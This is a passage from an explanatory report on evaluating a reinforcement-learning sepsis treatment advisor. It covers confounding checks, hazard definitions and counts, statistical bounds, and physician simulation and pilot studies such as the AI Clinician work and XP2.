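An even weaker confounder could make the result statistically uncertain. *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* treats the E-value for the confidence limit nearer to 1 as the more important of the two. For OVISS that limit is 0.91. Its square root is 0.954, the inverse of that is 1.048, and the resulting E-value is about 1.27. A confounder with risk ratios of 1.27 could therefore shift the interval to include 1, the value for no effect.

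An E-value doesn't show whether such a confounder exists, so someone has to judge that from clinical knowledge. In septic shock, a weak heart or a delay in draining an abscess could easily have effects of this size. The 0.81 is therefore weak evidence that following the rule would save lives.

### Negative controls and changed assumptions

A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect unless something is wrong with the analysis. Kalimouttou and colleagues ran two and repeated the main analysis under other assumptions.

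| Analysis | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added (Pittsburgh data) | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour | Not significant |
| Equal weights for the parts of the reward | Not significant |
| Negative control: death in an odd or even time block | 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44) |
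| Negative control: vasopressin for everyone two hours after onset | 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30) |

Both negative controls came out as hoped, but neither is very informative. *Negative controls and how to use them* explains that a control can detect confounding only if the same unmeasured factors affect it. A weak heart makes death more likely, but no more so in odd-numbered hours than in even-numbered ones, so the first control would probably find nothing even if the main result were badly confounded. The second could share some of the confounding, but starting vasopressin at two hours might affect survival, in which case it is not a negative control. *Negative controls*, a paper on their pitfalls, adds that biases in opposite directions can cancel out and produce a reassuring null result.

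A silent study could include a better control, such as whether the patient could walk unaided the week before admission. Treatment in intensive care can't change that, but frailty affects both physicians' choices and survival. If patients whose care matched the advice were fitter beforehand than the others, even after the usual adjustments, the two groups were not comparable. The team would have to collect this information and keep it out of the adjustments.

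The other rows of the table show that the result depends on modelling choices. Two-hour steps are as defensible as one-hour steps, and nobody knows the right reward weights, so a robust finding should hold under both changes. Loss of significance does not prove that there is no effect, however, since an estimate can lose significance by becoming less precise.

### An apparent gain in stroke care

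Recorded factors can also cause confounding if the analysis doesn't fully adjust for them. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the 2026 stroke study, examined learned policies for drugs that prevent blood clots, using data from 44,894 patients in its registry. It based the reward on disability after three months, scored from 0 to 6. To test for confounding, it predicted each patient's disability from information available before treatment and used the difference between actual and predicted disability as the reward.

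| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, minus prediction | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Both disability and deterioration, minus predictions | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, minus prediction | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

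The apparent gains were small to begin with. The gain of 0.0101 is equivalent to about 0.06 points on the disability scale. Once the reward no longer included patients' initial prognosis, none of the gains was statistically significant. The adjustment might also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by the study's estimate, but that is too little to explain the change.

The study calls this "reward-embedded confounding". Subtracting a number fixed before treatment from the reward changes the true value of every policy by the same amount, so it can't change the true gap between two given policies. The estimate probably changed because the original evaluation had not fully adjusted for severity, or because the program learned a different policy from the new reward.

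The result of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally suggest that only a very strong confounder could explain it. According to the study, E-values concern factors outside the data and so miss this problem. The study's calculation is also unusual because it divides the gain by its standard error before converting it to a risk ratio. A more precise estimate of the same tiny gain would therefore have a higher E-value. The 18.37 mostly reflects precision, so it isn't comparable with the 1.46 from OVISS.

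A silent-study team can run the same test by predicting each patient's chance of survival at hour 0. A survivor with a predicted chance of 90% would score 0.1, and one with 40% would score 0.6. If the advisor's advantage disappears under this reward, it was probably due to differences between the patients.

### Asking physicians for their reasons

Investigators in a silent study can ask physicians why they chose a dose while the physicians still remember, which a team working with a stored database can't do. The questions must not reveal the advice, so a research nurse should ask about one randomly chosen decision per patient, whether or not the advisor agreed with it. The nurse should ask after the four-hour window has closed but before anyone knows whether the patient will survive, and should keep the answers out of the medical record.

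Suppose the hypothetical 400-patient study collects these answers, and 300 decisions matched the advice. Physicians mention an uncharted sign of a weak heart in 30 of the 300 matching cases (10%) and 40 of the 100 non-matching cases (40%). If a weak heart multiplies the risk of death by 1.5, it raises average mortality by a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05 in the matching group and 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.20 in the non-matching group. This difference alone would produce a risk ratio of 1.05 / 1.20 = 0.875 in favour of the advice.

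If the observed ratio is 0.80, this correction changes it to about 0.91 (0.80 / 0.875). The remaining association could still be due to other reasons, or to chance in so small a sample. Physicians may also give a tidier reason afterwards than the one they acted on. Even so, their answers make it possible to count some of the hidden factors instead of only speculating about them.

### Sensitivity bounds

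Investigators can also calculate how much an estimate could change if unrecorded reasons affected treatment by a given amount. The stroke study cites methods by Namkoong and colleagues and by Kallus and Zhou for unmeasured confounding in a series of decisions. A simple version assumes a limit on how much a hidden factor can change the odds of receiving the recommended dose.

In the earlier single-decision example, physicians gave the recommended dose to 320 of 400 patients, and 80 of the 320 (25%) died. The probability of receiving that dose was 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If a hidden factor could halve or double those odds, the true probability for any patient would lie between 0.67 and 0.89, and the weight (1 divided by that probability) would lie between 1.125 and 1.5.

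In the worst case, all 80 patients who died should have had the higher weight and all 240 survivors the lower one:

(80 × 1.5) / (80 × 1.5 + 240 × 1.125) = 30.8%

Reversing the weights gives 20%. If mortality under the physicians' care was 28%, the team can't tell whether the advice would have helped.

The range widens quickly because the weights multiply across decisions. If care matched the advice for three decisions in a row and 25% of those patients died, the same hidden factor would give a range from 12% to 44%. Over all 18 decisions, the bounds would be too wide to be useful. A team should report them for the first decision or two, and choose the assumed strength of the hidden factor before seeing the result. The team can estimate a realistic value from the physicians' answers or from how strongly a known factor, such as lactate, affects treatment.

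### Expert judgements of untried doses

Another option is to ask experts what would have happened under the dose the patient didn't get. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, showed that adding such judgements to the data as if they were extra patients causes bias.

Suppose one patient survives and another dies, and the dose makes no difference in either case, so the survival rate is 50% under any policy. An expert correctly judges that the first patient would also have survived on the other dose. If the analyst adds this judgment as a third record, the survival rate appears to be about 67%. Tang and Wiens avoid this error by giving each patient's real and imagined outcomes weights that add up to 1.

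For a series of decisions, their method gives the expert the harder task of estimating how the patient would fare if staff gave the untried dose and then followed the advisor for the rest of the stay. Few physicians could do this for a policy they have never seen in use. Tang and Wiens also tried the more realistic option of asking for judgements that assume ordinary care after the dose. The approach did better than standard importance sampling on small artificial problems and a simulator, even with imperfect judgements.

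In *CANDOR*, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that an estimate that uses inaccurate expert judgements can be worse than one that uses none. They compared three ways of adding judgements to a doubly robust estimator. The safest was to use them only in the outcome model and base the weighted correction on real outcomes. The estimate then stays unbiased even if the experts are systematically wrong, provided that physicians sometimes gave the recommended dose and analysts know how likely physicians were to give it. An uncharted ultrasound finding that influenced the dose violates the second condition, so the method mainly helps with scarce data, not with confounding.

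Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out which judgements are worth paying for when a policy makes a single decision. In the simplest case, where experts' answers vary as much as real outcomes do, each additional judgement about a dose keeps helping if

(expert's systematic error)² ≤ (1 − b) × σ² / 2n

where b is the probability that physicians choose that dose, σ² is the variance of the outcome and n is the number of real patients who received it. If b is 0.1 and survival is 70%, σ² is 0.21. With four real patients, experts can be wrong by up to about 15 percentage points on average. With 40, the limit is about 5 points, and beyond it a few judgements may help but a large number will not. In tests on artificial clinical data, choosing judgements this way cut the mean squared error by about 21% compared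 with using none.

Language models could supply judgements more cheaply. *APRIL* (2025) used them to predict later laboratory results in hospital patients who needed potassium or sodium, and converted these predictions into rewards. This improved the estimates, especially when the new policy differed greatly from past care. The result may not hold for a sepsis advisor, because a patient's potassium level an hour or two after an infusion is much easier to predict than survival 90 days after septic shock.

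The team should measure how accurate anyone's judgements are before using them. Experts can predict survival for patients on the doses they actually received, without knowing the outcome. If they predict that 80% will survive and only 70% do, they are too optimistic by 10 percentage points, though their error could be larger for doses the patients didn't receive. The experts also need to know what the treating physician knew. An expert who reads only the record of the man with the weak heart would probably predict that 500 mL of fluid would have helped him, so the case should include the nurse's notes on the physician's reasons.

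## Counting dangerous recommendations

Experts often can't tell whether a patient would have survived on a different dose, but they can usually recognise a plainly dangerous one, so investigators in a silent study can search the stored advice for such doses. In the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), two of the AI Clinician's developers compare dangerous advice to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. A car that does this is clearly not ready for the road, although one that avoids it may still be unsafe in other ways.

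### Writing the definitions

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used a safety-engineering method to list what can go wrong with a vasopressor. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant applied five prompts to the treatment: omission, commission (doing something nobody intended), early, late and incorrect. They identified six hazards, including no vasopressor, an unnecessary one and a sudden change of dose. They set "early" aside because research on early vasopressors was still under way. A silent-study team should likewise avoid calling advice hazardous when specialists disagree about it.

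Each hazard then needs a definition precise enough for a computer to apply to the record. The thresholds below are examples, and a real team would ask its own specialists to set them.

| Part of the definition | Withholding a needed vasopressor | Giving fluid to an overloaded patient |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's condition | At least 30 mL/kg of fluid already given; mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg; latest lactate 4 mmol/L or more | Fluid balance (fluid in minus fluid out) above 10% of body weight; fluid on the lungs in an imaging report; pressure 65 mmHg or more; lactate below 2 mmol/L |
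| Duration | Pressure below 55 at every reading for 30 minutes, with at least three readings | Rising need for oxygen over the past four hours |
| Recommended dose | Norepinephrine below 0.05 µg/kg/min, or below the patient's current dose | 500 mL or more over the next four hours, not counting fluid used to dilute drugs |
| Exceptions | A recorded limit on treatment, or a lower pressure target that a physician had already set | Active bleeding or another large loss of fluid |

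The pressure threshold is well below the usual target of 65 mmHg because *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes growing doubt that a single target suits every patient. The minimum dose stops an advisor from avoiding the first hazard by recommending only a trace of norepinephrine. The computer should check individual pressure readings rather than four-hour averages.

An exception should count only if someone recorded it before the decision point. Otherwise, analysts could search for one after seeing dangerous advice. They should also repeat the count with blood pressure thresholds of 50 and 60 mmHg, because advice that narrowly misses the definition is hardly safer than advice that meets it. If the advisor outputs a dose level instead of an exact dose, the protocol has to specify how to convert the level to a dose.

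### The AI Clinician's four hazards

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the AI Clinician against written safety requirements. To their knowledge, this was the first successful attempt to define and test such requirements for a reinforcement-learning advisor across several hazards. The team, which included some of the AI Clinician's developers, defined four hazards and counted them at 984,269 data points from the stored Boston records. The last column below applies the frequency of each hazard to the 7,200 decisions in the hypothetical 400-patient study.

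| Hazard | Data points where the condition held | Physicians took the hazardous action | Expected chances to observe it in 7,200 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour, with pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 53.7% | 213 |
| B. Maximum vasopressor (above 0.65 µg/kg/min), with pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% | 870 |
| C. No fluid, with pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure (5 mmHg or less) | 661 | 53.8% | 5 |
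| D. Maximum fluid (above 240 mL an hour), with pressure of 75 or more, a fluid balance above 10 litres and high central venous pressure (15 or more) | 9,409 | 37.4% | 69 |

Festor and colleagues used central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient had too little or too much fluid. They acknowledged that it is a poor guide.

Overall, physicians took a hazardous action at about 2.2% of data points (21,489), and the AI Clinician recommended one at about 2.0% (20,079). Its rate was significantly lower for three of the hazards, but not for hazard C. The published total for physicians is 1,000 lower than the sum of the table's four counts (22,489). Some cases could fall under both A and C, but that would account for at most 356 of the difference.

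The comparison probably makes the advisor look better than it should. Hazard A accounts for about 70% of the physicians' count, and Festor and colleagues say that the data probably still included some dying patients in whom physicians had deliberately left low blood pressure untreated. Physicians also tended to leave low pressure untreated in patients with lower SOFA scores and lactate, perhaps because those patients were otherwise fairly well. This is why the first worked definition requires a raised lactate. Physicians had good reasons to treat some other patients unusually, for example by aiming for a high blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage.

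The statistical test treated every data point as independent, although each patient supplied many. By this test, the overall counts differ by about 7 standard errors. With the design effect of 6.1 assumed earlier, that drops to about 2.8, so the overall difference might still be significant, but a barely significant result for a single hazard would not be.

The team then retrained the advisor with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous action. Hazardous recommendations fell to 18,929 (1.9% of data points), 12% below the physicians' published total. The retrained version recommended low-dose vasopressors more often. Under hazard A, any dose of vasopressor counts as treatment, so some of the improvement could come from doses too small to help.

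A penalty of 30 points also doesn't prevent the advisor from recommending a hazardous action. Survival adds 100 points and death subtracts 100, so the penalty is equivalent to a drop of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival, ignoring the discount. The advisor will still recommend the action if it estimates that the action improves survival by more than that, even when the estimate is wrong. For this reason, Zhao warns against representing firm clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards. The team can instead use a rule that blocks the action. The count for that hazard will then always be zero, so the team should also log what the advisor would have recommended without the rule.

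Festor and colleagues report that retraining barely affected performance, with an estimated value of 90, compared with 99.5 for the original advisor and 0 for physicians. On this scale, 99.5 means that almost nobody dies and 0 means that half of patients do, but actual mortality in the AI Clinician's data was about 22.5%. The values are therefore weak evidence that making the advisor safer barely reduced its performance. The hazard counts came from the training data, so they don't show how the retrained version would behave with new patients.

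Jia and colleagues had earlier found a larger problem in a different sepsis advisor. They counted patients whose vasopressor dose changed by more than 0.75 µg/kg/min in one step, which can cause a dangerous swing in blood pressure. Physicians made such a change for 60 of 2,160 test patients (3%), while the advisor recommended one for 756 (35%). After the team added the latest dose change to the advisor's inputs and penalised large jumps, the advisor's number fell to 170 (8%). The team judged this close enough to physicians' practice, although it is still nearly three times the physicians' number.

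### Later tests

Researchers have not settled on common definitions since 2022. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets a single safety limit for sepsis, a lactate of 8.5 mmol/L. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds graded penalties for high lactate, high blood pressure, low urine output and low oxygen, but in a task separate from sepsis. A lactate of 5 mmol/L is within the first paper's limit but gets 1.5 of a possible 2 penalty points under the second.

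Both schemes score the patient's condition, which works in a simulation where the program controls treatment. In a silent study, the patient's lactate at noon reflects the treatment physicians gave at 08:00. Investigators therefore have to define hazards by the dose recommended for a patient in a given condition, as Festor and colleagues did.

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, altered values in patients' records and observed how the recommended dose changed. One program lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, the opposite of what guidelines suggest. They warn that programs can learn such patterns from patients whose physicians were withdrawing treatment to keep them comfortable. A silent-study team can run this test on copies of its own records, which is especially useful for conditions that rarely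 appear in the study. But a patient whose lactate really rose from 2 to 8 would usually change in other ways too, so some altered records will contain combinations of values that no real patient could have.

### Reviewing cases

A computer can flag advice that meets a definition of dangerous, but clinicians have to judge whether the advice was dangerous for that patient. These reviewers should be independent of both the developers and the treating physicians, and should see everything known up to the decision point, including nurses' notes. Like the panel that compares doses, they should not know whether the advisor or a physician chose a dose, or whether the patient survived. The team should mix the flagged cases with unflagged advice and physicians' doses.

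Suppose the advisor makes 6,900 recommendations and the computer flags 60. Two reviewers separately judge each flagged recommendation. Both call 30 hazardous, neither objects to 18, and they disagree about the other 12. A third reviewer judges six of those 12 hazardous, bringing the total to 36. The report should also give the range from 30 to 42, because a different third reviewer might have judged the 12 disputed recommendations differently.

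Reviewers will probably disagree more about which recommendations are dangerous in a real study than in tests built around extreme doses. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors who piloted simulated sepsis cases agreed with 93% of the designers' safe and unsafe labels. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, five sepsis experts rated every treatment option for each written case before the experiment began. Rating every option this way prevents reviewers from favouring or penalising the advisor's choice, but it takes longer.

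The definitions will also miss some dangerous recommendations, so reviewers need to check a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they examine 300 of the 6,840 unflagged recommendations, each from a different patient, and find three dangerous ones (1%), the estimated total is about 68, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 198. That estimate is nearly twice the number found among the flagged recommendations. The team can improve the definitions afterwards, but has to test the new ones on new patients.

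Reviewers should grade severity as if staff gave the recommended dose for the full four hours and nobody corrected it. Three grades would be enough: unlikely to injure, likely to cause temporary injury, and likely to cause lasting injury or death. The report should describe each case in the most severe grade individually.

Jia and colleagues listed 19 possible causes of a sudden dose change. Five concern the advisor's design or training, and five concern its inputs, such as a wrong unit or another patient's test result. The other nine involve equipment, nurses or doctors, including a doctor who accepts bad advice. In a silent test, these nine can't turn the advisor's advice into treatment because nobody sees it.

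The team can separate the first two groups by rerunning the locked software with corrected inputs. In the earlier example, a nurse charted a blood pressure of 57 as 75 and corrected it after the noon recommendation. If the advisor withheld norepinephrine at 75 but recommends it at 57, the data caused the error. If it still withholds the drug at 57, the policy is at fault. Data and policy errors need different fixes, but the safety count should include both because physicians would have seen the same bad advice either way.

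The computer must also apply the hazard definitions to the corrected record. If it checks only the live inputs, it will read a pressure of 75 and flag nothing. Even this check will miss some data faults. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of "insensible" fluid loss, which the electronic record can't capture. Software may therefore recommend more fluid for a patient whom the clinician can see is waterlogged, and only a reviewer with notes from the bedside could catch that error.

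### What no events can prove

Suppose the reviewers check all the advice for all 400 patients and find nothing hazardous. The true risk could still be above zero. If a proportion p of patients would receive at least one hazardous recommendation, the chance of finding none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

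For 400 patients this gives a bound of 0.75%, or about one patient in 133. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 patients with no events. If sites each enrolled five patients a week, that would take more than 11 years at one site, or a little over a year at ten. One event among the 400 raises the bound to about 1.2%.

These figures assume that reviewers catch all hazardous advice. If they catch only 80%, the bound for 400 event-free patients is 0.93%. The figures also assume that the software stays the same throughout. If it is repaired after patient 150, only the remaining 250 patients count, and the bound is 1.2%.

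An analyst who treats the 7,200 decisions as independent will calculate 3/7,200, or 0.04%, and the advisor will seem 18 times safer. Suppose the advisor gives hazardous advice at every decision for patients with a rare heart condition that affects one patient in 200. The true rate is then 0.5% of decisions. There is a 13% chance that none of the 400 patients has the condition, in which case the study will find no hazardous advice. If the decisions were independent, the team would almost certainly see at least one event.

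The design effect can't solve this problem when there are no events, because the data contain no information about how events cluster. Counting patients is safest. If hazardous advice does occur, the report should give the number of patients affected and the number of recommendations, since six hazardous recommendations in a row for one patient may reflect a single mistake.

### Smaller groups of patients

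The bound gets much weaker for subgroups, and the mistake of counting decisions makes this hard to notice.

| Event-free patients | Upper bound per patient | Bound if decisions are wrongly treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.75% | 0.04% |
| 200 aged 65 or over | 1.5% | 0.08% |
| 40 on dialysis | 7.2% | 0.4% |
| 10 with severe heart failure | 26% | 1.7% |

Even if the advisor makes no dangerous recommendations for ten patients with severe heart failure, it could still endanger a quarter of such patients. Zhao warns that finding no difference in noisy data is not evidence of equal effect, so a count of zero in two groups doesn't show that the advice is equally safe for both.

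The same calculation applies to each hazard, but it counts only the patients who meet that hazard's condition, because the hazard can't appear in anyone else. If 60 of the 400 patients ever have the low blood pressure and raised lactate in the first worked definition, and the study records no events, the upper bound on the risk for those 60 is 4.9%. For Festor's hazard C, the expected number of relevant decisions is only about five, and they might all come from one patient.

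The team should choose subgroups before the study and should not define them by illness severity alone. *Indirect Influences* estimated that its AI policy outperformed clinicians' care by 2.97 points overall (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61), with a similar advantage in patients with high SOFA scores. But among patients with abnormal findings in several organ systems, the policy scored 2.98 points below the clinicians (−6.24 to 1.38), significantly worse than its result in other patients. These off-policy estimates have weaknesses, but they give a reason to examine complicated cases separately.

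### Hazard and harm

A hazardous recommendation in a silent study harms nobody because nobody receives it. To estimate the harm such recommendations would cause in use, investigators would also need to know how often physicians would follow them and how often the dose would then injure the patient. With made-up rates, if physicians followed 10% of the 36 hazardous recommendations and 5% of those caused serious injury, the expected number of injuries would be 0.18. A silent study can't measure either rate. Physicians may reject much of the worst advice, as most did in a simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025).

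An advisor can also cause harm without making any single dangerous recommendation. If its doses were slightly too high and raised mortality by one percentage point, four more of the 400 patients would die.

Advice that is acceptable once may be dangerous when staff follow it repeatedly. Suppose the advisor recommends 400 mL of fluid every four hours for a 70 kg patient. Each recommendation is below the 500 mL threshold, but over 72 hours they add up to 7.2 litres, which could overload the patient. In the silent study, her physicians stop after one litre. She never becomes overloaded, so investigators never learn whether the advisor would have stopped recommending fluid if she had. Frost and colleagues describe how such errors can compound when one mistake leads to an unfamiliar state in which the program is likely to make another.

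Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, examined whole courses of treatment instead of single decisions. His software finds the states a policy can lead to and calculates the exact probability of events along the way. These probabilities are exact only for the model of patients, which came from about 17,000 stored records. He tested a policy that achieved the best possible survival in that model and found that it relied mainly on earlier doses instead of the patient's changing condition.

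A silent study could easily make such a policy look safe. Physicians chose the doses given before each decision point, so an advisor that roughly repeats those doses will seldom recommend anything alarming. Once staff began to follow the advisor, more and more of the earlier doses would be ones it had recommended.

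## From silent running to simulation, pilot and randomised trial

Once physicians can see the advice, investigators are testing the physician and the advisor together. The patient may receive the advisor's dose, the dose the physician had planned or a dose in between.

Physicians can then err by following advice that is worse than what they would otherwise have done (*over-reliance*) or by rejecting advice that would have been better (*wrongful rejection*). Imperial's registration of a simulation study, *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), gives reason to expect both, since clinicians have often ignored AI alerts but may also trust such software too much.

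Suppose the advisor and the physicians disagree about 100 patients. The advisor's dose would be better for 60 of them and the physicians' for the other 40, always by the same amount. If physicians followed all the advice, 60 patients would gain and 40 would lose, a net gain of 20. If they accepted 80% of the good advice and 20% of the bad, the net gain would be 48 − 8 = 40, twice as many. If they accepted 40% of the good advice and 60% of the bad, the gains and losses would cancel out. Researchers quoted in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) therefore recommend testing software and users together, with good, mediocre and poor advice.

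### The 2025 simulation

Festor and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 with 38 intensive-care physicians. Each physician assessed six simulated sepsis patients in a mock hospital room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The physician proposed fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour, saw the advice on a screen and proposed doses again. The physician then said whether they would stop the advised dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

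The researchers wrote the advice themselves, so the study did not test the AI Clinician. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a very large increase in vasopressor dose for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

| Physician's response | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
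|---|---|---|
| Would stop the dose | 29% | 83% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Would stop the dose or asked for an opinion | Not reported | 92% |

The paper's abstract reports that 92% of physicians rejected unsafe advice, but this includes physicians who asked for help without saying they would stop the dose. A senior colleague, if available, would probably have stopped it. 83% of physicians (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) said they would stop the dose themselves, so physicians would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses go ahead.

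Junior physicians asked for an opinion much more often than senior ones (70% vs 28%). The paper reports that juniors stopped 79% of unsafe doses and seniors 83%, a difference that was not significant. These figures don't quite fit an overall rate of 83%, which should lie between them. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the "nurse" also made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, had intended to stop the unsafe dose but were persuaded not to.

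The screen offered four kinds of explanation, including the measurements that had most influenced the advice and the predicted effect on short-term mortality. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the physicians, who looked at the advisor's screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but did not look more at the explanations or go back to the chart and monitor. This suggests they recognised a bad dose from the dose itself. The study compared safe with unsafe advice but did not compare screens with and without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations changed anyone's decision.

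Physicians might catch less of the unsafe advice in practice than they did in the simulation. There, the unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the physicians knew that the advisor had never been tested prospectively. A third of the advice was also unsafe, which would keep physicians alert. In the hypothetical silent study, reviewers confirmed 36 hazardous recommendations among 6,900, so a physician would see one in about every 190. If physicians stopped advice at the simulation's rates, they would stop 30 of the 36 hazardous recommendations and about 1,990 of the others. Only one stop in 68 would involve hazardous advice, and physicians who disagree with the advisor that often may give up reading its recommendations.

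In the simulation, "safe" advice meant only that the advice was not dangerous, and some physicians who stopped it may have had a better dose in mind. The 29% therefore does not measure how often physicians were wrong to reject advice.

### AI Clinician Explorer

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues used recommendations from a real model. They rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records from 18,143 patients and gave it an interface called AI Clinician Explorer. Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians made decisions about four past patients while thinking aloud on a video call. The team chose cases in which the advice differed from what clinicians had most often done.

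Each clinician treated the first patient without advice. For the second, the screen showed the advice as plain text. For the third, it added the measurements that most influenced the model's assessment of the patient, and for the fourth, it ranked five possible treatments instead. For each of the two treatments, clinicians chose whether to start or increase it, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. Their choices matched the advice on both treatments about 42% of the time when they saw it and 33% when they didn't. With only 24 decisions made without advice, the margin of error on that difference is about 22 percentage points, so the results are consistent with the advice having no influence or a large one.

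On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the advice 0.8 points more useful when the screen showed which measurements had influenced it than when it showed only text. They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.1 points higher. Their agreement with the advice hardly changed. Clinicians always saw the screens in the same order, so growing familiarity may explain some of the higher ratings.

The recordings were more informative than the averages, because clinicians used the advice in four different ways.

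| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It changed none of their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and rejected, adjusted or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | They accepted all of it or none of it |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

Negotiation, the most common pattern, can produce treatments that nobody has evaluated. In the earlier example, the advisor recommended less fluid at 08:00 than the woman's physicians gave, and added a little norepinephrine. A physician who accepted the smaller volume but delayed the norepinephrine would give less treatment than either plan called for. A silent study's hazard count covers only the advisor's complete recommendations, so before a pilot, reviewers should also judge what would happen if staff followed only the fluid advice or only the vasopressor advice.

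Some of the clinicians' objections concerned the AI Clinician's design. One said a recommendation of 75 mL over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her". Others were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for four hours. Eleven wanted more bedside information, such as an ultrasound scan or the response to raising the patient's legs.

Advice can also influence physicians who don't follow it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) showed 25 physicians in specialist training several kinds of AI screen. For one patient, every screen mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a screen for this patient considered a diuretic, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the twelve decided to give it. The paper reports that no hospital has adopted an AI system that recommends sepsis treatment.

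### XP2

Imperial College London designed XP2 (NCT05748301) to move the AI Clinician from XP1's off-duty evaluators to the bedside. According to its registry entry, the software would run in real time on dedicated computers in four intensive care units, three at Imperial's hospitals and one at University College London Hospitals. Patients had to be within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis. Imperial wanted to find out whether this was feasible before a large randomised trial.

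Only senior registrars, fellows and consultants would use the system. Imperial left nurses out until later studies to focus on prescribers first. That makes the pilot simpler but less realistic. Festor and colleagues note that intensive-care physicians usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the bedside nurse adjust the dose to reach it. A physician in XP2 could accept a recommended dose at noon, and the nurse could change it ten minutes later.

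Most of the ten registered outcomes concern feasibility, such as how many patients staff identify each week, how often doctors use the system, how long it takes to respond and how often it fails. Each doctor would also record whether the dose seemed right and whether the advice would change the prescription. Imperial planned to interview two participants at the end. The investigators would also collect SOFA scores and deaths, but the study has no comparison group.

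The registry does not show that XP2 took place. Syfrah's copy of the entry lists the study's status as "unknown", while other copies still list it as not yet recruiting. Imperial last updated the entry in February 2023, when it planned to run the study from 28 February to 30 June that year. Syfrah's timeline marks both dates as "completed", but these are the planned dates, and none of the copies gives an actual number of patients or any results.

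Imperial registered XP2 as an observational study of "the feasibility of running the AI Clinician in real time". The protocol assigns no treatment, and the doctors decide what to give. But doctors are asked whether they will modify their prescription because of the advice, so the study could change patients' care. XP2 is therefore a pilot in which doctors see the advice, and it needs the safeguards of one even though it is registered as observational.

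The target of 64 participants includes doctors and patients, but Imperial does not give the number of each. There could be 16 doctors and 48 patients, for example.

| Question | What 48 patients can show |
|---|---|
| How often do doctors open the advice for a new patient? | If half the time, a margin of error of ±14 points |
| Does a fault that affects 5% of patients appear at least once? | 91% chance |
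| Does a fault that affects 1% of patients appear at least once? | 38% chance |
| What is the risk if no patient has a serious event? | Up to 6.1% of patients (upper 95% bound) |
| What is mortality? | If 14 die, 29%, with a margin of error of ±13 points |

A study of this size can reveal common practical problems, but it provides almost no information about survival. If investigators split the 48 patients into two equal groups, mortality would have to fall from 30% to nearly zero for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

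### Conditions for starting a displayed pilot

The hypothetical team has finished its silent study of 400 patients and wants to show the advice to physicians treating 48 new ones. It should set the conditions for doing so before it sees the silent study's results.

| Entry condition | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|
| Advice that could cause lasting injury or death | Upper 95% bound below 1% of patients |
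| Stable advice | Same vasopressor level from live and final records in 95% of cases where either recommends the drug |
| Rehearsal | In simulation, physicians stop at least 90% of the hazardous recommendations found in the silent study, not counting requests for help |
| Software | The version from the silent study, with dose limits added and tested on the stored inputs |
| Approval | The ethics committee and device regulator know that the advice can affect care |

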